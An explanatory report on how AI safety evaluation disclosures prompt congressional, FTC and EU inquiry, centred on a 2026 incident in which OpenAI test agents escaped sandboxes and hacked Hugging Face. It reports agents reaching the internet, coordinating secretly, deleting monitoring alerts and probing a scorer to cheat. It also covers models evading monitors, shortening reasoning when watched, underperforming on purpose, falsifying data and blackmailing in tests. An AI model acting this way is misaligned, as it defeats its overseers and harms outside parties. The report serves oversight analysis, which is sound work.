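# How disclosures of AI safety evaluations lead to legislative and regulatory inquiry

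## What safety evaluations are, and who can demand answers about them

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves as its developer intends, or stays under human control. Developers, outside organisations and governments run these tests mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Legislators and regulators are interested in the results because they can seldom find out for themselves what a new model can do. They learn of some results from documents the developer publishes, and of others from incident notices, employees or the press. They usually then request more information, and these requests are sometimes legally binding but often are not. Safety evaluations drew wide political attention in 2026, after OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts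 AI models and datasets.

### What a test measures and what it leaves behind

Evaluators test for a dangerous ability by giving the model a harmless stand-in for a harmful task, such as breaking into a simulated company network or answering laboratory questions that would stump someone trying to make a pathogen. They test behaviour by giving the model a chance to do something its developer does not want, such as cheating on a programming task whose answer key it can access, and counting how often it does so. Tests of control examine the safeguards around the model. They might check whether monitoring software detects a forbidden action, or whether a sandbox (a computing environment sealed off from the outside) is actually sealed.

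A score from such a test is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. The same model can do far better with ten attempts than with one, or with better software tools. A low score may therefore understate what a model can do, because the evaluators may not have got the best out of it. A high score against a stand-in target may not carry over to a real one, which may have defenders.

The developer runs most of the tests because it has the model first and can see inside it, but it also has a conflict of interest because it wants to sell the product. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, do not have that conflict, but they depend on the developer for access, including how long they can test and which version they can use. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute have also mostly relied on voluntary access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's main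 law on AI, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and may request access to the model, including its source code. It can use this power when a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate what the Act calls systemic risks, which are roughly risks of large-scale harm.

Each test produces logs of the commands the model issued and the replies it received. Many models also write out their reasoning before acting. These reasoning traces are useful, though they may not match what produced the action. Evaluators turn the logs into scores, and staff compare the scores with the company's safety framework, its published policy on which results require which safeguards. Someone then decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards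 are required. The developer includes some of this information in the system card, a document published with the model to report its evaluations and safeguards.

### One result in four versions

In an invented example, a developer gives a new model 40 tasks, each a break-in to a small simulated network. The model tries each task ten times, producing raw logs of 400 runs. It succeeds in 48 runs, or 12%, and solves 14 different tasks, or 35%, at least once. In two runs it finds an unintended way out of the sandbox and sends requests to a real server on the internet. The company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model "can solve a third" of the tasks.

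An internal memo to the executive who decides on release gives both percentages, argues for counting by attempt, notes that one engineer disagrees, and attributes the two stray runs to a sandbox fault. The published system card reports success in 12% of attempts, which is below the threshold, and says that staff fixed a configuration error during testing. An employee tells a newspaper about the stray runs, and the newspaper reports that an AI tried to escape from the laboratory.

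Nothing in the system card is false. Legislators usually have only the card and the newspaper, and a legislator in that position will probably ask about the escape. She has no reason to ask why the company counted by attempt, although the decision on safeguards depended on that choice. She could learn this from the memo, and an expert could check the memo against the logs. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold logs, which can contain working attack methods, and hundreds of long transcripts are of little use to an office with nobody to read them. Her access to the logs depends largely on which legal instrument she can use.

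### The instruments compared

The table puts the main American and EU instruments in rough order of legal force.

| Instrument | Who may use it | Does the law require an answer? | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight letter | Any member of Congress, alone or in a group | No | Bad publicity, perhaps a tougher request later |
| Invitation to testify | A congressional committee | No | The same, with a subpoena as a possible next step |
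| Committee investigation | A committee acting within its jurisdiction | Only where a subpoena backs the request | Depends on whether the committee will issue one |
| Subpoena from Congress | Most House chairs alone; most Senate chairs with the consent of the senior minority member | Yes | Prosecution, with up to a year in prison, or a civil suit |
| Civil investigative demand | US Federal Trade Commission | Yes | A court order, then contempt of court |
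| EU request for information | European Commission | Yes, on the wording of the Act | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Court action | Regulators, state attorneys general, private parties with a claim | Yes, under court rules and orders | Penalties from the judge, including contempt |

### Asking and compelling in Congress

An oversight letter is a list of written questions with a nonbinding deadline. House Democrats sent OpenAI one with 23 questions in August 2026. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints.

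Companies often answer requests of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and their staff, calls informal contacts and voluntary requests the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. They are more efficient than a legal fight, but the answers can be poor. The Supreme Court remarked in 1927 that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete", and a company that replies to a letter chooses what to attach, which in the invented case would be the system card.

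A congressional committee may invite an executive to testify, and the executive may decline. A wilfully false statement under oath on a material point is perjury, provided that enough committee members are present (normally two in the House and one in the Senate). Even without an oath, a wilfully false statement in a congressional investigation can bring up to five years in prison. This second offence covers inquiries under the authority of a "committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress". That wording fits an interview with committee staff well, but fits a letter from a single member poorly.

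A committee investigation combines these tools. The committee must stay within its jurisdiction and have a legislative purpose, meaning the facts it seeks could bear on a law Congress might pass. The deposition may be the most useful tool in a dispute about an evaluation. It is a private interview under oath that committee lawyers can conduct with no member present. For the 2025–26 Congress, the House gave all its standing committees except the Rules Committee the power to take depositions. A committee could use them to question both the engineer who disagreed and the executive who overruled him.

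A subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents, can be used to obtain the memo and the logs. The recipient generally cannot ask a court to strike it down in advance, and instead has to refuse to comply and then raise objections when Congress tries to enforce it. The Congressional Research Service describes two main ways Congress can do that. It can refer the refusal for criminal prosecution as contempt of Congress, normally after a vote of the full House or Senate, but the Justice Department claims the right to decide whether to prosecute, and a conviction does not necessarily produce the documents. It can also bring a civil suit for an order to comply, which is better suited to obtaining the documents because anyone who defies the order is in contempt of court. Corruptly withholding, altering or destroying records to obstruct the inquiry is a separate crime. When a committee subpoenas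 a third party that holds the records, such as an outside evaluator, courts have been more willing to hear an early challenge from the party whose records they are.

Congress's power to compel answers rests mostly with the majority party. The House and the Senate each delegate the power to their committees, and committee rules mostly pass it on to the chair, who comes from the majority party. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), neither individual members nor ranking members, the senior minority members of committees, may open an official investigation or issue a subpoena, though all of them may seek voluntary cooperation.

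In the vast majority of House committees, the chair can sign a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. Senate chairs mostly need the ranking member's consent, which gives the minority a say it lacks in the House. The exceptions are the chairs of the Senate's homeland security committee and its investigations subcommittee, who can act alone. If a House committee does meet to consider a subpoena, it follows the procedure for amending a bill, and members may offer amendments and motions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*. A minority member could offer one then, but would need votes from the majority for it to pass. Press accounts sometimes obscure these rules. One headline on Stanciuc's article names Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, as the only person who could put AI executives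 under oath, but a willing committee chair could do it too.

The minority still has some leverage. Its members question witnesses at hearings and can call a few of their own, and senators can delay unrelated business until they get what they want. By statute, seven members of the House oversight committee or five of the Senate's homeland security committee can request information from a federal agency, and the agency "shall" provide it. Such a request might cover a government institute's test results but not a company's files, and courts have not settled whether members can enforce it. The House now requires the committee's chair to be one of the seven, so the minority there can no longer make a request on its own.

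Elections change who holds these powers. Democrats, in the minority throughout 2026, take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Those who become chairs will be able to compel answers to questions they could previously only ask in letters.

### Regulators and courts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can start an investigation without a vote in Congress. It can issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony, which FTC guidance for businesses likens to a subpoena. A company that objects must first petition the Commission. If it still refuses to comply, the Commission can ask a federal district court to enforce the demand (FTC, 2025). Petitions rarely succeed, and the National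 Law Review's *FTC CIDs, Motions to Quash and Properly Preserving Objections* notes that, with few exceptions, they become public, while the investigation might otherwise have stayed confidential. A company that petitions to keep its test logs secret may therefore reveal that the FTC has requested them.

The FTC is limited by subject matter. In the invented case, it could ask whether the words "below the threshold" misled customers, but it would have a harder time asking whether a model that solves 35% of the tasks should be on sale. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, from CBS News, reported that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations when it sent demands to the two companies in October 2026.

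The European Commission can ask about safety directly, because the AI Act obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A request under *Article 91* must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider "shall supply" what the Commission requests. *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, both for failing to answer and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. (*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for refused requests, but the Act's current text does not support this.) The Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas the FTC needs a judge and Congress needs a judge or a prosecutor.

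The legal form of the AI Office's first requests is somewhat unclear. The Office, the Commission unit that enforces the Act, headed them "Simple request for information" in August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, for certain AI systems (products built on a model), the recipient need not answer a "simple" request, though a false answer can still bring a fine. Article 91, which governs the models, makes no such distinction, so a provider would probably be unwise to take the heading as meaning that it need not answer.

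If the answers do not suffice, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation under Article 92. A letter, a subpoena or an FTC demand, by contrast, mostly obtains what the developer already has, so its value depends on how well the developer tested. Under Article 93 the Commission can then request safeguards, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It is less clear whether the Commission has enough people to do this. Christoph describes the responsible unit as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller.

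Court action comes last in the table because a judge can order disclosure and punish refusal. In an American civil suit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and produce witnesses for questioning under oath. Bringing a suit requires a legal claim. Eight state attorneys general based theirs on consumer protection law when they sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Engadget reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Lawsuits are slow, however, and a settlement or confidentiality order can keep the documents from everyone outside the case.

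### From result to rule

The full process from test to law has five steps. Someone produces a result, someone releases it, an outsider notices it and asks questions, a body with the power to compel a fuller answer does so, and lawmakers or an agency use what they have learned to write a rule. The process can stop at any step.

In the invented case, the 35% exists only because the evaluators allowed ten attempts per task. With one attempt, there would have been nothing to release. The figure stays in the memo unless the company or an employee discloses it. If the company had published it deep in a long system card, a legislator's staff might still have missed it and written to the company about the escape instead. The company may send a polite reply that repeats the system card, and if the legislator is in the minority, the inquiry can end there. A committee chair can go further, and so can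 a regulator if the question falls within its statute.

Obtaining complete records does not by itself create a binding rule. To become law, a federal bill must pass both chambers and either avoid a presidential veto or have Congress override it. An agency can use rulemaking, the procedure for issuing binding rules, only where a statute authorizes it. Not every case follows the steps in order. A full voluntary answer makes compulsion unnecessary, and legislators can draft a bill in response to a newspaper story. A congressional committee must have a legislative purpose to investigate and compel answers, but it does not have to legislate once it has them.

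## Evaluation reports that companies publish

A system card is often the first detailed account of a new model that a legislator's staff can read. The developer decides what goes into it. Officials have based questions on a card's contents and complained when a card was published late.

### What a system card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is a fairly typical example. OpenAI released the model, which writes and runs code for users, in February 2026. The card covers the model's handling of harmful requests, its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, and its ability to break into computers and speed up AI research. It then describes the safeguards and lists the risks that OpenAI thinks remain.

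Some of the results are unflattering. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a message that got past the model's cyber safeguards. The message drew forbidden answers to about 78% of a set of requests when testers could try each request up to 200 times. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose and that its written reasoning in some cases included the phrase "optimizing for survival".

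OpenAI describes the safeguards part of the card as a public summary of a longer internal report, which it withheld because some details could help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, used the internal report in judging the safeguards sufficient. A legislator can therefore read the group's conclusion but cannot check all the evidence for it.

Other omissions are harder to spot. In one test the model attacked simulated company networks, and OpenAI counted a network as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. The card lists only a pass or a fail for each network, so readers can't tell whether the model succeeded once or every time.

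### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI's safety framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It passed the company's thresholds on all three cyber tests and got into 12 of 15 simulated networks, while its predecessor got into 8. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders. It treated the model as High as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

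OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls for a model rated High in cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment safeguards protect against a model that works against its own developer, for example by sabotaging research or evading monitoring. The list of safeguards sets no other condition, but the adjacent description of the risk refers to a model rated High in cybersecurity "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

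The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards in its own framework. The group argued that this broke SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In the model's system card, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

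OpenAI's reading has some support in the text, and it makes practical sense because a model that cannot act alone for long is less able to defeat the people watching it. But the phrase OpenAI relies on explains the risk, and the requirement does not depend on it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had said that the 2025 text "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of a High cyber model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The timing also counts against OpenAI, which published its clarification in the same document that announced the first model to which the rule might apply, because a company that can explain its rule at that moment is not very tightly bound by it.

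If OpenAI's reading is right, its decision depends on the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI acknowledged it had no robust test. It relied on substitutes, such as the public benchmark TerminalBench, and on the judgement of its staff. This is hard to reconcile with its treatment of hacking, where it took uncertainty as a reason to apply the stronger safeguards. The evidence in the card is mixed. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a suite from Irregular, an outside security company.

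The complaint also has a weak point, because the framework ties the misalignment safeguards to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to the public without them would not in itself have been a breach. The complaint is stronger on internal use. OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. If the requirement applied, OpenAI's own account suggests the company had not met it.

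The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. Enforcement agencies ordinarily take this position, but it meant that in February nobody outside the office could tell whether a complaint about a published evaluation had led to anything.

In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Casar (2026) and other House Democrats revived the argument in a 23-question letter. In question 22, they reviewed the February decision and asked what OpenAI was doing to comply with its framework, "Now that OpenAI models clearly demonstrate such autonomous capabilities". Much of the background they gave was accurate. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had announced work on evaluations for long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had acknowledged in the February card that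 robust ones did not yet exist.

But the question described the misalignment safeguards as "prescribed" by the framework, which takes the Midas Project's side in a dispute the question did not mention. The models involved in July were also different from GPT-5.3-Codex. Their autonomy is a good reason to ask about safeguards from then on, but it cannot establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, and the question did not ask OpenAI to defend the February judgement.

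OpenAI replied to the letter on 31 August. Two days later, Casar (2026) followed up with a list of questions he considered unanswered, including how OpenAI had classified the models in the July incident and whether the required safeguards had been in place. The list did not include Question 22. OpenAI came close to answering that question the next day in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which stated that the framework required safeguards even for internal deployment because of Astra's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. OpenAI was now applying the requirement according to its own interpretation.

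The February card also reported a result more relevant to the events of July, which the August letter did not cite. In one simulated network, the model set off so many alerts that it was blocked from finishing the exercise. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. The exercise was about evading defences, so this was not clearly cheating, but OpenAI had not intended that route. After staff closed the gap, the model kept trying similar methods without success. When the House members asked in August whether OpenAI had seen agents try to "cheat, game, or defeat" its other evaluations, they could have cited this example and asked what the company had done about it.

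### GPT-6 Astra and the question of monitoring

Developers use other models to scan a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, for signs of misconduct. A model's monitorability is how well such scanning can catch its misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary the company published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, disclosed that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, sent OpenAI a letter with seven questions, two of them about Astra. In the fifth, he asked why OpenAI had deployed a model that it knew to be harder to hold to account, weeks after the company's agents had evaded safeguards and hacked other companies.

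| What OpenAI disclosed about Astra | What Blumenthal wrote |
|---|---|
| "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol" | "less monitorable" |
| It "can sometimes evade our internal monitors when asked to perform certain sabotage tasks" | "more prone to attempting to evade monitoring" |
| Telling it about a monitor "can result in the model disproportionately shortening its CoT" | It "concealed its internal thought process when it was aware of being monitored" |

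The first row is a fair match. In the second, the letter presents an ability as an inclination. OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors and found that it sometimes could. That result does not show how often the model would try without the instruction, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

The third row is closer to what OpenAI found, which was that mentioning a monitor could be enough to make the model write less, and that this occasionally let it escape detection. But "concealed" implies a motive that the test did not establish. When OpenAI examined cases in which Astra described a forbidden workaround in mild terms, it wrote that the wording was not necessarily evidence of deliberate obfuscation.

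OpenAI's summary did not describe its results entirely fairly either. It said the findings were "largely based on adversarial evaluations", meaning tests in which the company pushes the model to hide things. The full card also reports a decline when the model was not told to hide anything. Under those conditions, Astra's written reasoning gave a monitor less useful information than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, and Astra more often wrote almost nothing. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions also did worse at most lengths, although monitors that saw only the actions did better. The letter cited posts on the social network X for the disclosure and the warning about Astra's design. The card would have given Blumenthal better evidence that monitoring had become harder, but less support for the charge that Astra was inclined to evade it.

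The company's main reassurance was that Astra is better aligned, so there is less misconduct to catch. Apollo Research's results give this only limited support. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had three days for its tests, and at one high reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 41% of samples that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way.

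The fourth question in the letter asked whether OpenAI had assessed how changes to Astra's design would affect oversight of its reasoning. The changes allow a model to do more of its computation without writing it down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Questions to a single company can only partly address that concern. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

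OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" the new design did not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. Astra can also do much more than its predecessors without written reasoning, and OpenAI did not say in the same passage whether the design explained that, so part of the senator's question remains open.

In the card, OpenAI pledged not to accept further declines in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that its models are aligned. It did not say what the limit is, which would have been a good question to ask.

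On the day of Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI also revised the card. It expanded the description of the alignment tests' limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and removed a chart comparing models. In the change log, OpenAI says it made the edits for clarity and does not link them to the letter. Because cards can change, it helps to save a dated copy when relying on one in an official inquiry.

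### When the report is late or missing

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short evaluation report, some weeks later. In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments, which Google and other developers made voluntarily at a summit in Seoul in 2024, include being open about safety testing. Google said it was keeping them.

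A complaint like this is much easier to make than one about monitorability, because it mostly requires comparing two dates. But a late card shows only that the public had to wait. It doesn't show whether the model was dangerous or how well the company had tested it. And since the commitments were voluntary, the parliamentarians could embarrass Google but could not penalize it.

In the United States, senators have made a similar complaint about the government's own judgements. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August 2026 five Senate Democrats asked the Trump administration to explain how it was overseeing these models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Senator Warner's office, called the administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazard. The senators considered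 the standards for judging a model's risk to national security opaque. In their letter, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) also published, they warned that companies might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off access to American ones. A developer's card gives the developer's reasons for releasing a model, so it cannot explain the government's objections.

### Quoting a test as if it were an event

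Some of the most quotable results in system cards come from scenarios that researchers invented. The card for GPT-4, from March 2023, describes an exercise in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a fictional company in which the model learns from emails that it will be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. In one version, the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement.

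One-sentence summaries of both stories usually leave out the test setting. "An AI blackmailed an engineer", for example, omits that the engineer was fictional. The 84% figure applies only to that scenario, but it is easy to misread as the rate in ordinary use. Companies also use these results in political settings. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee in June 2025 that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor.

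Officials can defend citing artificial tests by saying they have little other evidence. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* argues that developers largely decide how to evaluate models and what information reaches the government. Without these tests, a legislator would often have no evidence to cite until someone got hurt.

This is a good reason to use the card, but it does not excuse leaving out the test conditions, which are usually in the same document. Blumenthal could have added in a few words that OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade its monitors. The omission also weakens the inquiry, because a company can correct the description without answering the harder question.

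A result from an artificial test may still matter. The Astra card includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that gave the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulated setting. The model went outside the permitted targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Quoting only the first figure would make the model sound much harder to control than quoting only the second.

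Astra often considered in its reasoning that the scene might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected the model's behavior. If the model attacked only targets it correctly identified as simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence about its behavior in the real world. But the institute pointed to earlier security incidents in which other developers' models wrongly identified part of their surroundings as simulated, then acted outside their limits on real systems.

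## How companies escalate and disclose incidents found in testing

Companies can usually wait until they publish the system card to disclose a test score. Waiting is riskier when a model under test gets into someone else's computers, because the owner may be losing data without knowing why. Staff have to escalate the finding within the company, and someone there has to pass it on, for the owner and the authorities to hear in time. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in had ended a week earlier, and some OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble in late May.

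### Who decides, according to company policy

OpenAI handles worrying results separately from worrying events. Results that bear on a capability threshold go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security practices.

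OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and EU law, outlines its internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A warning may come from monitoring software, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff assess whether the event counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the relevant teams. Responders contain the problem and look for its cause. The company also works out whether the law requires a report, or whether it would be "advisable" to tell anyone else.

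The outline omits most of what mattered in July, including who can stop a test and when the board must be told of an incident. OpenAI may warn a company whose systems a model has entered if it thinks this advisable, but the outline does not require it to, and the only deadlines are those in the law.

It is also unclear how far the framework covered the model behind the July attack. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal models, when the risk is that they evade oversight. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that only a few employees used. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May, two days after its agents first got past the company's internet controls.

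The policies of the other leading developers left a similar gap in 2025. Under the versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force that year, a Responsible Scaling Officer was to receive staff reports that the company had broken the policy and alert the board to serious cases. Anthropic also promised to notify a US government body when a model needed more than the baseline level of protection. The policy's list of emergencies to prepare for included a security incident involving a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a severe way around a released model's safeguards, but not a model under test breaking into another company.

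The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a narrower trigger. The company aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level of ability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A fairly weak model that damaged somebody's server would not have met that test. OpenAI's outline is more useful here because it starts from an event rather than an ability, but it leaves more to the company's discretion afterward.

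Board oversight also depends on what the board learns. OpenAI was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee by 21 July. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, saw early signs that the nonprofit parent was not overseeing the company as closely as it was meant to under the restructuring agreements, and that it might lack the staff and access to do so. The campaign acknowledged that much of the relevant information is not public.

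### The warnings before the attack

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) found ways to message one another and reach the internet from supposedly sealed environments, and hundreds of them then took part in a hack of Hugging Face that exposed private data.

The agents first got past OpenAI's internet controls on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, as OpenAI disclosed in its technical report of 26 August. Agents were already active on Hugging Face on 26 May, using other people's leaked access tokens to create a repository. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

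On 27 June a security tool flagged agents probing the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a very difficult hacking test, and found that the agents were using a shared software server as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised against stopping the test, saying it wasn't necessary. Their advice is easier to understand given that a hacking test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking.

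OpenAI's response to the second alert is harder to excuse. Heavy use by the agents knocked the server out late on 4 July, and on 5 July responders found an unauthorized user on it and other signs of a takeover with administrator rights. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight UTC.

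In his September letter to OpenAI, Casar wrote that the company had let its tests continue after each alert. That is accurate for June, but in July OpenAI interrupted the tests and made repairs. Those repairs addressed the server but not the agents that had learned to cooperate. OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July response, although its responders had identified the board eight days earlier and another team had seen signs of it in May.

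OpenAI handled the software flaw much better, reporting it to JFrog, the maker of the server software, on 6 July, within about a day of finding the damage. Security teams have an established routine for reporting flaws to suppliers, but OpenAI seems to have had no equally clear routine for agents that leave notes for one another. It later wrote that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

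According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the August report showed that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI also conceded in the summary that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

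### How OpenAI found out

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. The company detected and stopped it, and told the public on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know which model was responsible. It had told law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens, and it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

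OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected any of its own data.

On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's systems. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys.

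At first, nobody at OpenAI connected the incident with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while cleaning up after its own break-in. It also reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the affair. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that the two incidents were probably the same one, and told the public the next day.

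OpenAI took a long time to learn of the attack, but disclosed it within about a day of finding out. This makes disclosure rules harder to design, because a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident puts no pressure on the company to discover it sooner.

### What each disclosure added or corrected

The public learned the story in instalments over about six weeks.

| Date | Disclosure | What it added |
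|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's notice | An AI agent of unknown origin had broken in |
| 21 July | OpenAI's first statement | OpenAI's models were responsible, during a test with reduced safeguards |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI's updates | The main model was a research prototype; agents had also used four accounts on other services; outside reviewers were at work |
| 29 July | Hugging Face's post-mortem | Code and evidence from the victim's systems |
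| 5 August | OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference | The activity had begun in May, and agents had cooperated through a message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report and summary | A full chronology, including the alerts of 27 June and 5 July |

Some later instalments changed the meaning of earlier ones. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader would probably have taken this to mean that OpenAI had noticed the attack on Hugging Face. The August chronology shows that the alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and the company connected it to the attack only with help from Hugging Face. The July sentence was defensible, but the House Democrats still had to ask in August whether OpenAI had identified the breach before or after Hugging Face did.

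In the same July statement, OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated". By then, agents had been finding ways out of it for eight weeks. At least one team had noticed in May, but whoever wrote the statement may not have known.

OpenAI's account of the agents' motive also changed. In July it wrote that the models had broken in to steal the answers to the test. By late August it had found that most agents already had the answer they needed, and kept going to learn how the automatic scorer worked because they thought it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack gained them nothing. The change in motive matters to legislators because hiding the answers better would prevent an attack meant to steal them, but not one meant to learn how the scorer works.

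OpenAI also revised its description of the models. The July statement referred to "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later the company explained that this was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and that it had deactivated it. The August report adds that on 29 July, the day after that assurance, staff found and shut down another version from the same model family. It also describes a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, that took over OpenAI's server on 19 July using material the earlier agents had left behind. Both facts are consistent with the July assurance that no model planned for release had attacked Hugging Face, but they make it less reassuring.

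### Delays at four companies

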